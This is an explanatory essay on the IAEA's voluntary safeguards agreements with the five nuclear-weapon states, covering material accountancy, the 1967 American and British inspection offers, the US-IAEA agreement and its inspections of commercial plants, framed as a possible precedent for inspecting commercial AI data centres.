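# Voluntary IAEA safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states, and what they suggest for inspecting commercial but not state AI

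## What nuclear safeguards check and who must accept them

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, measurements, seals, cameras and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check what states declare about their nuclear material. Most countries must accept them under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty exempts the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All five have still signed agreements letting the IAEA inspect civilian plants they have listed themselves, but not military sites. This could be a precedent for artificial intelligence, where a government might let inspectors into companies' data centres but not give them access to its own military and intelligence systems.

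### Why one plant can serve reactors or bombs

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers want about 90 per cent. An enrichment plant raises the share by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges, each of which separates the two isotopes slightly. The same centrifuges can make weapons material if the operator feeds the 4 per cent product back in and enriches it further. Enriching natural uranium to 4 per cent takes roughly two-thirds of the separating work needed to reach 90 per cent, because it removes most of the uranium-238.

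The other route to a bomb uses plutonium. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel among intensely radioactive waste. A reprocessing plant chops up the fuel, dissolves it in acid and chemically separates the plutonium, which a power company can blend into fresh reactor fuel or a weapons laboratory can make into a bomb core.

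The IAEA's safeguards rules of the 1960s, which the NPT Briefing Book reprints in *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), start from the fact that peaceful nuclear technology is "closely coupled" with the production of weapons material. Inspectors still treat enrichment and reprocessing as the sensitive steps. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), its planners estimate how long a state would need to complete each possible route to a bomb's worth of material, and they assign more inspection effort to short routes that run through enrichment or reprocessing plants.

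Since the building itself reveals so little about its owner's intentions, inspectors follow the material.

### How inspectors count nuclear material

Nuclear material accountancy is like stocktaking in a warehouse, except that much of the stock is powder, liquid or gas moving through pipes. It is done within a material balance area, which is a plant, or part of one, where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves and take stock of everything inside. The operator begins an accounting period, often a year, with a measured opening stock and then records each receipt and shipment, so the books show how much material should be there at any moment.

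At the end of the period the operator takes a physical inventory. This means stopping the process or running it down, draining vessels as far as possible, and measuring all the material on hand. The state reports the figures to the IAEA, whose inspectors then make their own checks on a sample. They count containers and compare the tags with the records. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* describes two ways of going further: non-destructive assay, which measures an item's nuclear content without significantly altering it, and destructive analysis, in which a laboratory alters a small sample to measure it more exactly. The difference between the books and the physical inventory is the material unaccounted for:

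**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Take an area that opens the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. The books show 210 kg. The operator measures 208 kg:

200 kg + 50 kg − 40 kg − 208 kg = 2 kg

Perhaps somebody took 2 kg of plutonium. Perhaps it is stuck to the inside of a pipe, or the scales read slightly low.

The IAEA judges such a gap against the significant quantity, which the U.S. Department of Energy defines as the approximate amount of material with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium it is 8 kg, so the gap in the example is a quarter of a significant quantity. For highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) it is 25 kg of uranium-235, and for uranium below that level it is 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium.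 A bomb can contain less than these working thresholds, since the weapon dropped on Nagasaki held about 6 kg of plutonium.

The time allowed for detection also depends on the material. For states under compulsory inspection, the traditional goal is to detect the loss of a significant quantity of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month if the material has not been in a reactor, and within three months if it has. The goal is one year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing before it can be used in a weapon.

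The significance of the missing 2 kg depends on how accurate the measurements are. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four figures has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent. The errors are then 1 kg, 0.25 kg, 0.2 kg and 1.04 kg. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 1.5 kg here. A plant that had lost no material would still show a shortfall of 2 kg or more about one year in eleven, so the gap calls for a second look but doesn't prove that material was lost. With the same errors, a loss of 8 kg would be easy to detect.

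If the plant handled ten times as much plutonium with equally good instruments, the combined error would grow to about 15 kg. If inspectors set the alarm to go off one time in twenty when no plutonium is missing, the threshold would be about 24 kg, and removing 8 kg would set it off only about one time in seven. Large reprocessing plants have this problem. An error that is a tiny percentage of the plutonium handled can still exceed the amount needed for a bomb, and better bookkeeping cannot remove it.

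Seals and cameras reduce the need for repeat measurements. Once inspectors have measured a container, they can close it with a seal that shows signs of tampering. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they can rely on the earlier measurement. Cameras serve a similar purpose where operators must move material, and some instruments run for months without an inspector present and send their data off site. Safeguards specialists call the result "continuity of knowledge". Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals checked in 2025.

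Inspectors can lose track of nuclear material more easily than they can regain it. Iran had declared its stock of highly enriched uranium, and inspectors had once known where it was. In June 2026 the European Union expressed "grave concern" in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* that the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about declared material at several Iranian facilities, because Iran was not cooperating. Accountancy depends on continued access, because even a truthful declaration cannot show where the material is years later.

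### Who must accept inspection

Article III of the NPT makes safeguards compulsory, but only for non-nuclear-weapon states. Each must conclude an agreement with the IAEA and accept safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use, so that the IAEA can verify that none of it goes into nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified, the last of them China, which tested its first bomb in 1964. Liou's *Legally bound*, written for the IAEA, puts the number of non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty at 186 in 2022.

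What a state signs depends on its standing under the treaty.

A *comprehensive safeguards agreement* is the compulsory kind. The IAEA says it covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere. The word "peaceful" matters because the NPT does not forbid some military uses, such as submarine fuel. The European Union noted that the IAEA was still consulting states that plan nuclear-powered navies about the arrangements their agreements would require.

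*Item-specific agreements* are older, and today they apply in India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. They cover only the material, plants and equipment they name. For those items, the state's promise is broader than in a comprehensive agreement, because the state agrees not to use them for any military purpose, explosive or otherwise.

The five nuclear-weapon states have *voluntary offer agreements*, which grew out of offers that the United States and Britain made in 1967. The state gives the IAEA a list of civilian facilities (the listed facilities), and the IAEA may choose which of them to inspect (the selected facilities). The U.S. Department of Energy gives two practical reasons for these inspections. Inspectors can try out new methods and equipment, and they can save effort by checking material in the exporting country before it travels to a state under compulsory inspection.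 Liou adds that the IAEA applies safeguards to large amounts of plutonium in the United Kingdom.

Almost all states under IAEA safeguards have comprehensive agreements. The IAEA's results for 2025, as El Balad reported them in *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, covered 190 states, of which 182 had comprehensive agreements, three had item-specific agreements and five had voluntary offer agreements. Some counts give 191, and the difference is probably North Korea, which has an agreement on paper but no inspectors. At the end of 2025, three non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT had no comprehensive agreement in force. Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026, which raises the number of states with comprehensive agreements to 184 and leaves one state without one.

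The IAEA cannot punish anyone. Its Director General reports a suspected breach to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The inspectorate is also small for its task. The U.S. Department of Energy put it at about 270 inspectors around 2020, with some 148 million euros a year for verification worldwide. Every inspection in a country that already has nuclear weapons therefore uses effort that could go to a country without them.

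### Correct declarations and complete ones

The checks in the worked example above test only whether a declaration is correct. Inspectors found the 208 kg that the state reported. A declaration is complete if it also includes everything the state had to report. A country could keep perfect books at one declared plant and run a second plant that it never declared. Inspectors at the first plant would find every figure correct, but the declaration would be incomplete.

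Iraq did roughly this while it was a party to the NPT. Inspectors visited the sites it had declared, but according to the Arms Control Association, Iraq evaded safeguards by exploiting the IAEA's practice of looking only at declared facilities and material. The extent of the secret programme came out in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the Security Council had given inspectors far wider powers. Accountancy worked better in North Korea in 1992, when inspectors' findings did not match the state's first declaration and they concluded that it was hiding an unknown quantity of plutonium. Checks on declared material can therefore sometimes expose an omission if the hidden activity has left traces in the declared activity, though they did not do so in Iraq.

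In 1995 the IAEA's Board confirmed that comprehensive agreements exist to verify completeness as well as correctness. Inspectors needed more legal authority to do that in practice, so in 1997 the Board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol. The Protocol widens the declaration to include uranium mines, fuel research and the manufacture of equipment, and gives inspectors short-notice access to places beyond the declared plants. In Europe, IAEA inspectors also work alongside Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which has run its own safeguards over its members' civil nuclear material since before the NPT existed.

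How much the IAEA can claim about a country therefore depends on what that country has signed, and the wording of its yearly conclusions varies to match. These are the results for 2025 as El Balad gives them, with Iran left out because the IAEA treated it separately:

| What the state has in force | States | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation finished | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities |
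| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation unfinished | 63 | Declared material stayed in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 32 | Declared material stayed in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated protocol for states with little or no nuclear material | 11 | No conclusion |
| Item-specific agreement | 3 | The items under safeguards stayed in peaceful activities |
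| Voluntary offer agreement | 5 | Material under safeguards in selected facilities stayed in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as the agreement allows |

Only the conclusion in the first row covers a whole country. The IAEA calls it the "broader conclusion" and has to renew it every year. Fewer than half of the states with comprehensive agreements have it, so the compulsory system is itself an imperfect standard for judging the voluntary one.

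The 63 states in the second row might move up once the IAEA finishes its evaluation, but the five nuclear-weapon states in the last row cannot, however well the inspections go. A voluntary offer agreement does not require them to declare all their nuclear material, so inspectors have no such declaration to check for completeness. All five also have Additional Protocols, but the IAEA lets states with voluntary offers choose which measures of the model text to accept. The IAEA's newest planning method, which starts from the routes by which a state might acquire material for a bomb, does not yet cover the five; the IAEA intends to consider extending it to them later. Inspectors at a selected British or French plant can establish that the plutonium in the store matches the books, but the agreement does not cover what the same government makes at its weapons sites.

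## Why the United States and Britain offered inspections in 1967

The two offers came out of the NPT negotiations in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which the United States and the Soviet Union chaired jointly. By the start of 1967 the two had tentatively agreed on the basic bargain that states with nuclear weapons would not hand them over and states without them would not acquire them. They had not settled Article III, on safeguards. The American drafts required inspection only in states without nuclear weapons. America's allies objected because Japan and the five non-nuclear members of the European Community (West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) would have inspectors in their nuclear plants, while their American and British competitors would not.

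### Lost production and lost secrets

The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation writes in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency* that the allies feared safeguards would interfere with the efficient running of commercial plants, and that inspectors with access to buildings and records would compromise trade secrets. These two fears called for different remedies.

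Interference costs money because a plant loses output while it stops for a physical inventory. Japan objected to safeguards on these grounds. In September 1967 its ambassador in Geneva, Tanaka, told Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, that Japanese industry disliked the IAEA's existing rules. He feared that the latest Soviet draft would freeze those rules and let the Soviet Union demand inspection of every facility. He argued that the treaty need only state that safeguards check the flow of material (declassified negotiating history, U.S. Department of State, 2018). The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025) wrote in a shorter internal history, also declassified, that Japan considered the existing system too intrusive and thought it would jeopardise the country's nuclear industry.

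Roberto Gaja, a senior official in Italy's Foreign Ministry, warned US Assistant Secretary of State Leddy that the treaty might shift investment to France. He said it might undermine Euratom, the Community's own inspectorate. France would then escape Euratom's controls and, as a nuclear-weapon state, would face none from the IAEA, so companies might prefer to build their plants there. Leddy doubted that investment would move.

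West Germany's foreign minister, Willy Brandt, discussed industrial espionage with the American secretaries of state and defence in Washington on 8 and 9 February 1967, according to a chronology held by the National Security Archive. British diplomats heard similar worries in all six Community capitals that inspectors from the nuclear-weapon states might use their visits for commercial espionage, according to the University of Maryland. France, which had the bomb and did not intend to sign the treaty, worried about East European inspectors inside Euratom territory.

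The United States had a partial answer to this concern, because IAEA procedures let a host country veto individual inspectors. West Germany could refuse a particular Soviet or American inspector, but it would still have to admit someone, while a competitor in Pennsylvania would not have to admit any inspectors.

Besides their commercial worries, the West German and Italian governments wanted to preserve Euratom's inspectorate. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency also suspected some members of the West German government of using the safeguards issue to block the treaty. For those members, the talk of trade secrets may have been a pretext. But Japan, which had no Euratom to protect, also complained about the burden on industry.

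### Why the offers were voluntary

The obvious remedy was to make safeguards compulsory for all parties to the treaty, nuclear and non-nuclear, as Canada proposed in 1966. India later demanded the same, and Sweden wanted the nuclear powers to gradually accept inspection of their peaceful activities. The Soviet Union refused to allow any inspectors on its territory. In 1966 Britain was also unwilling to open its civilian plants.

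The United States had its own argument against compulsory inspection of the nuclear powers. Fisher told the Geneva committee in July 1966 that inspecting their peaceful activities would not be useful unless they also stopped producing material for weapons. Inspectors at a Japanese reactor would be checking Japan's promise not to make a bomb, but the United States was making no such promise. Even if inspectors accounted for all the plutonium at an American power station, the United States could still lawfully produce plutonium for warheads at a military reactor. Inspecting the power station therefore could not show whether the United States was keeping the treaty, and the case for doing it had to rest on fairness to the allies.

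Early in 1967 the United States asked Britain to join it in voluntarily placing peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards. Because the two governments would make the offer outside the treaty, the Soviet Union did not have to match it. At a NATO meeting on 13 September, well before the public knew of the plan, West Germany's ambassador, Grewe, said that the Anglo-American offer made the American draft treaty less discriminatory. Canada's representative said his government would reconsider its objection if the two countries made the undertaking publicly.

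### The offers of December 1967

On 2 December 1967, the twenty-fifth anniversary of the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect every American nuclear activity except those "with direct national security significance". The offer would take effect once inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty began in other countries. Johnson said that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards it would not accept itself.

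The offer covered government plants as well as private ones. *Nuclear Treaty Appeals* (1967), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, reported that it would open more than 80 reactors, and unnamed sources said that only six, all in military establishments, would stay closed. The newspaper also reported that the promise surprised diplomats, though some had already discussed it at NATO in September.

On 4 December Frederick Mulley, a British Foreign Office minister, told the House of Commons that Britain would offer an opportunity to apply "similar safeguards" on its territory, with exclusions "for national security reasons only", according to Hansard (1967), the official record of Parliament. Like Johnson's offer, this one would take effect only when inspections under the treaty began in the non-nuclear-weapon states, so neither country would have to accept inspections before its competitors did.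 Mulley would not yet name the plants. He thought France unlikely to follow and could give no assurance about the Soviet Union or China.

In the House of Lords the same afternoon, members immediately questioned the exclusion. Lord Ogmore asked how an inspector could do his work if the government might declare any particular inspection against the national interest. Lord Carrington, for the Conservative opposition, understood the aim of putting nuclear and non-nuclear powers on the same footing. But he said the government was exempting the one activity anybody would want to exempt, and so "in practice you are not doing very much".

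Lord Shackleton, the minister answering for the government, accepted the point. According to Hansard, he told the House that the undertaking was "no protection against the making of nuclear weapons by a nuclear Power". He thought the main issue was that inspectors might obtain commercial information. He also called what Britain was accepting a disadvantage, because inspection could be expensive.

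The offer was meant to share the burden of inspection, and the exclusion mattered much less for that purpose. A British fuel plant that halts production for an inventory loses the same output whether or not the government is making warheads elsewhere. Carrington's objection would be decisive if the offer had been meant to check on British weapons.

The offers answered the complaint about interference better than the one about espionage. If inspectors interrupt production at both American and German plants, neither country gains an advantage. But opening an American plant to inspection doesn't stop an inspector at a German plant from learning the company's secrets. At most, the offers gave the American and British governments their own reason to want strict confidentiality rules.

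### How far the offers won over the allies

The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, a U.S. government body assessing its own government's diplomacy, calls the offers "instrumental" in getting key industrialised countries to accept the treaty, and adds that West Germany and Japan publicly stressed the offers' importance. The internal history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency is less favourable. It records that the allies welcomed the announcements, but that these "did not produce an agreed position". Four days after Johnson spoke, West Germany would accept only one of the three drafts of Article III then under discussion, and only with political assurances. Italy would support none of them. On 12 December, according to Hansard (1967), Mulley told the Commons that the negotiations were still in much the same state as he had described on 2 November.

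The deadlock ended in January 1968, when the Soviet Union accepted the American draft of 2 November. In return, it wanted the United States to state publicly that safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA could only be IAEA safeguards. The dispute was about how the IAEA would work with Euratom, and the American and British inspection offers had no bearing on it.

The offers had a clearer effect on the complaint of discrimination. Canada dropped its objection in September 1967 because it knew the offers were coming. Brandt wrote to the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that West Germany would accept an arrangement in which the United States and Britain volunteered for controls and France stayed bound by Euratom's. The offers were thus one of several conditions for West Germany. They probably helped bring the industrial states into the treaty but could not have done so alone.

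The promise did not settle the matter. After the treaty came into force, several signatories with large nuclear industries were still waiting for satisfactory inspection rules before they ratified it. Werner Ungerer (1971), West Germany's representative to the international organisations in Vienna, wrote in *Safeguards*, a set of personal essays by negotiators, that the new rules had largely dispelled the industrial states' fear of discrimination. He said the fear would disappear entirely only when inspectors were also adequately safeguarding civilian material in the nuclear-weapon states, and when states had some practical experience of how the IAEA behaved.

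### The cost problem of 1970–71

A committee in Vienna had written those rules. The IAEA's Board set it up in April 1970, a month after the treaty came into force, to work out what the compulsory safeguards agreements should contain. The committee was open to every member state, and nearly 50 took part (IAEA 1971). It had completed its detailed provisions by March 1971, after 82 sessions.

The committee addressed the fear of espionage. Inspectors would normally go only to agreed strategic points in a plant, and the amount of inspection would have an upper limit. The IAEA could ask only for the minimum information it needed and had to keep commercial secrets confidential. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, writing in the same collection as Ungerer, explained the reasoning from the operator's side. If the fuel cycle is divided into blocks, inspectors can follow the material between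 them without examining the processes inside. Imai still insisted on "complete equality of treatment" above all else.

Inspecting American and British plants on the same terms as those in non-nuclear-weapon states would have been expensive. A delegate at the IAEA's 1970 General Conference called the financing of NPT safeguards the "most thorny issue" still open, according to the IAEA's record of the meeting, and the two offers made it worse. The American and British plants eligible for inspection would be as numerous as all those in the non-nuclear-weapon states. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation recalls that inspecting every eligible American and British plant would double the safeguards budget. On that estimate, half of the money would go to inspecting two countries that already had nuclear weapons and had not promised to stop making more.

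States outside the treaty did not want to pay for its inspections, and a number of developing countries inside it sided with them. The committee put the cost in the IAEA's regular budget, on terms that in practice held the developing countries' share at its 1971 level. Richer members, including the industrial states that had asked for equal treatment, would therefore pay most of any increase.

A group of non-nuclear-weapon states led by Australia proposed a solution. The IAEA would carry out full inspections only at American and British plants that were of advanced design or sensitive in international competition, and could inspect the rest less thoroughly. Italy, Japan and West Germany endorsed the proposal.

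Japan and West Germany's consent to inspections of only some plants is good evidence that they had wanted the offers to prevent a commercial disadvantage. An ordinary American power station sells electricity to its own region and takes no business from a Japanese company, so Japan loses little if it is not inspected. A plant that uses a new process or makes fuel for export competes directly with Japanese and German firms. The IAEA could inspect plants of that kind to show that American and British industry carried the burden of inspection where it affected trade, at much less than the cost of inspecting every plant.

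Australia and several other states also wanted every eligible plant to bear some of the burden of safeguards. In later consultations, the governments settled on lighter duties for plants that the IAEA had not selected for full inspection. Operators would supply design information, let inspectors verify it on site, keep accounts of their nuclear material and submit reports, but would not receive routine inspections. The IAEA feared that even this would create too much paperwork for its staff. The solution was a secondary selection, in which the IAEA could impose the lighter duties on all or only some of the remaining plants. The American agreement later put these duties in a separate protocol.

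In non-nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA gives priority to the shortest routes to a bomb, whereas Australia's test for choosing which American and British plants to inspect was commercial. A centrifuge enrichment plant could qualify under both tests, since it is a route to weapons material and valuable industrial technology. But an old store of separated plutonium would meet neither of Australia's criteria, even if it held enough for hundreds of bombs, because it has no advanced design and no foreign competitor.

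According to the preamble of the American agreement, signed in 1977, the United States made the offer to encourage states to join the treaty, by demonstrating that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the same reason in *International Safeguards*. The preamble adds that the agreement's purpose therefore "necessarily" differs from that of the compulsory agreements, and that the IAEA should spend no more on the American inspections than this purpose requires.

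## The United States agreement and its commercial plants

The IAEA could not act on Johnson's offer until thirteen years after he made it. Its Board approved the American agreement in September 1976, the two sides signed it in Vienna on 18 November 1977, and it entered into force on 9 December 1980, after the Senate had consented unanimously. By then the governments Johnson had hoped to win over had already ratified the treaty, West Germany and Italy in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

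The negotiators copied many technical provisions from the model for compulsory agreements, as the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation explains in the history it publishes with the agreement. They wrote new ones on who chooses the plants, when material may leave safeguards and what counts as a breach.

### Listing and selection

Under Article 1, the United States permits safeguards on nuclear material in every facility in the country except those associated with activities of direct national security significance. It gives the IAEA a list of the remaining facilities and may add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate". The exclusion allows only one ground for keeping a civilian plant off the list, but the wording on removals seems to let the government take a plant off for any reason.

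The difference has little practical effect, because the agreement does not define "direct national security significance". The Bureau says that the United States alone decides which facilities are eligible. The IAEA could in principle take a dispute over the phrase to arbitration under Article 21, but it would have to argue its case without any right to inspect the plant.

Article 2 lets the IAEA choose plants from the list without American consent. The agency must take account of one American requirement, to avoid discriminating between American companies in similar positions. If inspectors spent years at one fuel manufacturer and never visited its rivals, the manufacturer could make the same complaint against its own government that Japanese industry had made against the treaty.

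Article 3 requires inspectors at a selected plant to follow the same procedures as at a similar plant in a non-nuclear-weapon state. The offer depended on this, because milder inspections would have left foreign competitors with a heavier burden. The article also limits safeguards to material in the selected plants, so the IAEA does not check uranium at a plant that is listed but not selected.

The agreement limits how much inspection a plant can receive. For a plant that handles uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, Article 78 sets the yearly maximum, in days of work by one inspector, at:

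**maximum = 100 + 0.4 × E**

E is the plant's stock or yearly output, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". For enriched uranium, this is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A plant that ships 500 tonnes of 4 per cent uranium a year has an E of 500,000 × 0.04², or 800, so the IAEA may spend up to 420 inspector-days there. The limit for a power reactor is 50. The IAEA must also keep routine inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards, so it need not use the full allowance.

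### How material leaves safeguards

Under Article 12, the United States may withdraw material from a selected plant and send it to a place that is not on the list, and need only notify the IAEA in advance. Safeguards on the material end when it is withdrawn. Under Article 34, the United States may instead remove the whole plant from the list, again with advance notice, stating the amount and kind of nuclear material in the plant. It may remove a plant without advance notice "in exceptional circumstances," but the agreement gives no examples of these.

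The Bureau explains that the American offer places no limits on how the United States uses its nuclear material. The NPT allows the United States to make nuclear weapons, so American negotiators would not accept a safeguards agreement that required uranium to stay in civilian use.

Inspectors therefore have a different objective than in non-nuclear-weapon states, where they check that no material goes from peaceful use into nuclear explosives. Under Article 28 of the American agreement, they aim to detect in good time any withdrawal of significant quantities of nuclear material "other than in accordance with the terms of this Agreement".

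Suppose the IAEA has selected the fuel plant described above. The plant starts the year with 100 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, receives 500 tonnes and ships 490 tonnes to power stations as finished fuel. In May the United States notifies the IAEA that it will move 10 tonnes to an unlisted plant, and in June trucks take the uranium away. The operator enters the 10 tonnes in the books as a shipment, since the agreement's definition of a domestic shipment includes material leaving for an activity outside safeguards. In December the operator takes a physical inventory and, leaving measurement error aside, finds 100 tonnes:

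100 t + 500 t − 490 t − 10 t − 100 t = 0

No material is unaccounted for, and the United States has kept the agreement. The IAEA can truthfully report that material in the selected plants stayed in peaceful activities or left as the agreement allows. But the 10 tonnes contain 400 kg of uranium-235, more than five significant quantities, and inspectors have had no right to follow them since June. Enriching the 10 tonnes to 90 per cent, with 0.7 per cent left in the waste, would produce about 370 kg of weapons-grade uranium, or about 13 significant quantities of highly enriched uranium.

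Now suppose the same trucks leave in June but the United States has sent no notice and the operator has recorded no shipment. The books show 110 tonnes and the inventory finds 100. This time the United States has broken the agreement, even if the uranium went to the same place for the same purpose. (Some uranium in American plants carries a separate promise of peaceful use, made to the country that supplied it. That promise comes from supply agreements and would apply in both cases.)

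The notice still has some value, because the IAEA learns from it that material has left civilian use, and the operator's next report gives the quantity. Other countries may never find out, because Article 5 allows the IAEA to share specific information only with its Board and with staff who need it. The IAEA needs American consent to publish even a summary.

### Breach and termination

Articles 17 and 18 give the Board much the same powers as it has over a non-nuclear-weapon state. The Board may call on the United States to take urgent action to comply. If it finds a breach and the United States does not correct it within a reasonable time, the Board may report the breach to the UN Security Council, but the United States could veto any Council action against it. These powers apply only to breaches, and a notified withdrawal is not a breach.

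Article 26 keeps the agreement in force as long as the United States remains a party to the NPT. Either side may ask for changes so that the agreement continues to serve its original purpose, and if they cannot agree, either may end it with six months' notice. The United States therefore has no simple right to cancel the agreement, but it would have little need for one because it can remove plants from the list at any time.

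Article 22 sets a small minimum for the amount of material under safeguards. Older IAEA safeguards agreements covered particular items in the United States, and the new agreement suspended them on condition that at least an equivalent amount of material stayed under safeguards. In August 1981 the IAEA met one such obligation, for two kilograms of plutonium, by selecting a disused government research reactor that held plutonium.

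### Plants that only report

The protocol attached to the agreement imposes the lighter duties that Australia and others had wanted, requiring reports but no routine inspections. The IAEA may apply it to any listed plant it has not selected under the main agreement. The operator must report every change in stock and the result of each physical inventory. Inspectors may visit to check the design information, but they must give at least a week's notice.

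The IAEA therefore receives the company's figures without regularly measuring the uranium itself. It can check whether the figures are consistent and compare exports with what other countries report. If an American plant reports sending 20 tonnes of enriched uranium to Japan, the Japanese plant should report receiving 20 tonnes, and inspectors can measure the uranium there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States, writes in *Implementing IAEA Safeguards* that the benefit of reporting is that it improves the IAEA's knowledge of material moving into other countries.

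Reporting also makes a later inspection easier to start. If the IAEA moves a plant from the protocol to full selection, the design information and arrangements carry over where they meet the agreement's requirements. When inspections end, a plant can move from full selection to the protocol.

### Inspections in the 1980s

In 1962, long before the agreement, IAEA inspectors tested their procedures by inspecting three research reactors and a power reactor in the United States, according to White-Horton and Lane in *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*. Inspections under the agreement began in 1981. The United States had submitted a list of more than 200 facilities, from which the IAEA selected two operating power reactors and one commercial fuel plant. Inspectors made ad hoc visits while the parties negotiated detailed arrangements for each site. Those arrangements took effect in early 1982,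 and the IAEA then placed two more fuel plants under the reporting protocol.

Until 1988, the IAEA selected a different fuel plant and two different power reactors about every two years and released the previous ones from inspection. By the end of 1984 it had selected every American plant that made fuel for commercial power reactors, under either the main agreement or the protocol. This satisfied the requirement to treat similar American companies alike.

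White-Horton and Lane count 209 inspections at 14 facilities between 1981 and 1990, or about 21 a year for the whole country. The facilities were six nuclear power stations, six fuel plants, a storage site and a centrifuge enrichment plant. The IAEA had only about four or five facilities selected at a time, so inspectors probably visited each one every two or three months.

The rotation shared the burden fairly among American companies but not between American and foreign ones. An American fuel manufacturer had inspectors for about two years and then returned to sending reports, while a German or Japanese manufacturer had them for as long as its plant handled nuclear material. During those two years the procedures were the same as abroad, as Article 3 required, but the agreement did not specify how long inspections would last.

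Even this limited programme ended because the IAEA could not afford it. The IAEA selected no American facilities from 1990 to 1993, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* by the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP), which prepares American sites for foreign inspectors. Inspections resumed in 1994 with the United States reimbursing the IAEA, but they now mainly covered surplus weapons material. White-Horton and Lane count more than 600 inspections at five Department of Energy facilities after 1994, about three times as many as the whole programme carried out in the 1980s.

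Once Japan and West Germany had joined the NPT, they could no longer withhold ratification if the United States did too little. It is unsurprising, then, that inspection of ordinary American plants lapsed after the list had served its diplomatic purpose.

### The centrifuge plant at Portsmouth

Centrifuge enrichment plants are difficult to inspect because inspectors need to see the part the operator most wants to hide. They can weigh the uranium entering and leaving, but an operator could rearrange some pipes and enrich a small part of the uranium far beyond the declared level, or run undeclared uranium through the machines. To rule this out, inspectors need to enter the cascade halls, where thousands of linked centrifuges spin. The design of those centrifuges is a valuable trade secret and would also help a country build a plant for making weapons material.

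Between 1980 and 1983, the Hexapartite Safeguards Project brought together the IAEA, Euratom and six countries that were developing centrifuges (the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia) to work on safeguards for centrifuge plants. They agreed on "limited-frequency unannounced access". Inspectors may arrive without warning a limited number of times a year, and the operator must let them into the cascade halls within about two hours. They look at the pipework and the outside of the centrifuges, but not inside them, and compare what they see with earlier visits. Two hours is too little time for the operator to undo a rearrangement of the pipes.

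The United States used the new method at its own plant. In July 1983 it listed the Portsmouth Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant, which the Department of Energy was building in Ohio, and the IAEA selected it in August. Over the next two years, inspectors had limited-frequency unannounced access to the cascade halls. The Department of Energy cancelled the project in June 1985 and removed the nuclear material in July. The United States then took the plant off the list.

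The Portsmouth enrichment plant suited the offer better than any power station because it was of advanced design and would have competed for customers with Urenco, which ran the centrifuge plants of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. The Dutch and German governments had to let inspectors into Urenco's cascade halls, and the United States accepted the same intrusion into its government-owned plant. The trial shows that a government can admit inspectors to a secret technology if it negotiates in advance what they may see. However, it lasted only two years and ended before the plant began commercial production.

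The next American centrifuge plant under the agreement is Urenco's own, Urenco USA at Eunice, New Mexico, which enriches uranium to 5 per cent. The IAEA selected it under the reporting protocol, and White-Horton and Lane record one inspection there in 2014 and another in 2015. The NRC says that the IAEA has selected none of its licensed plants for inspection since 2010. Both accounts can be correct if inspectors went to Eunice to check the plant's design information, which the protocol allows.

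Urenco thus has plants under both systems. Its Dutch and German plants must accept inspection, while its American plant, in New Mexico, mostly sends reports. If full inspection is a significant burden for a centrifuge plant, the New Mexico plant has been spared most of it, which is the kind of advantage the 1967 offer was supposed to prevent.

### Keeping company secrets

DTIRP says the main security concern for the United States is that inspectors could learn classified and proprietary information. The agreement reduces this risk in several ways, most of which also protect companies in non-nuclear-weapon states.

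The United States has the usual right to reject individual inspectors, although the Board may consider the matter if repeated refusals impede inspections. American officials may accompany inspectors throughout a visit. Routine inspections cover only the agreed strategic points and the relevant records. If one step in a process involves a trade secret, the United States can ask for a special material balance area around it, so that inspectors measure only the material that enters and leaves.

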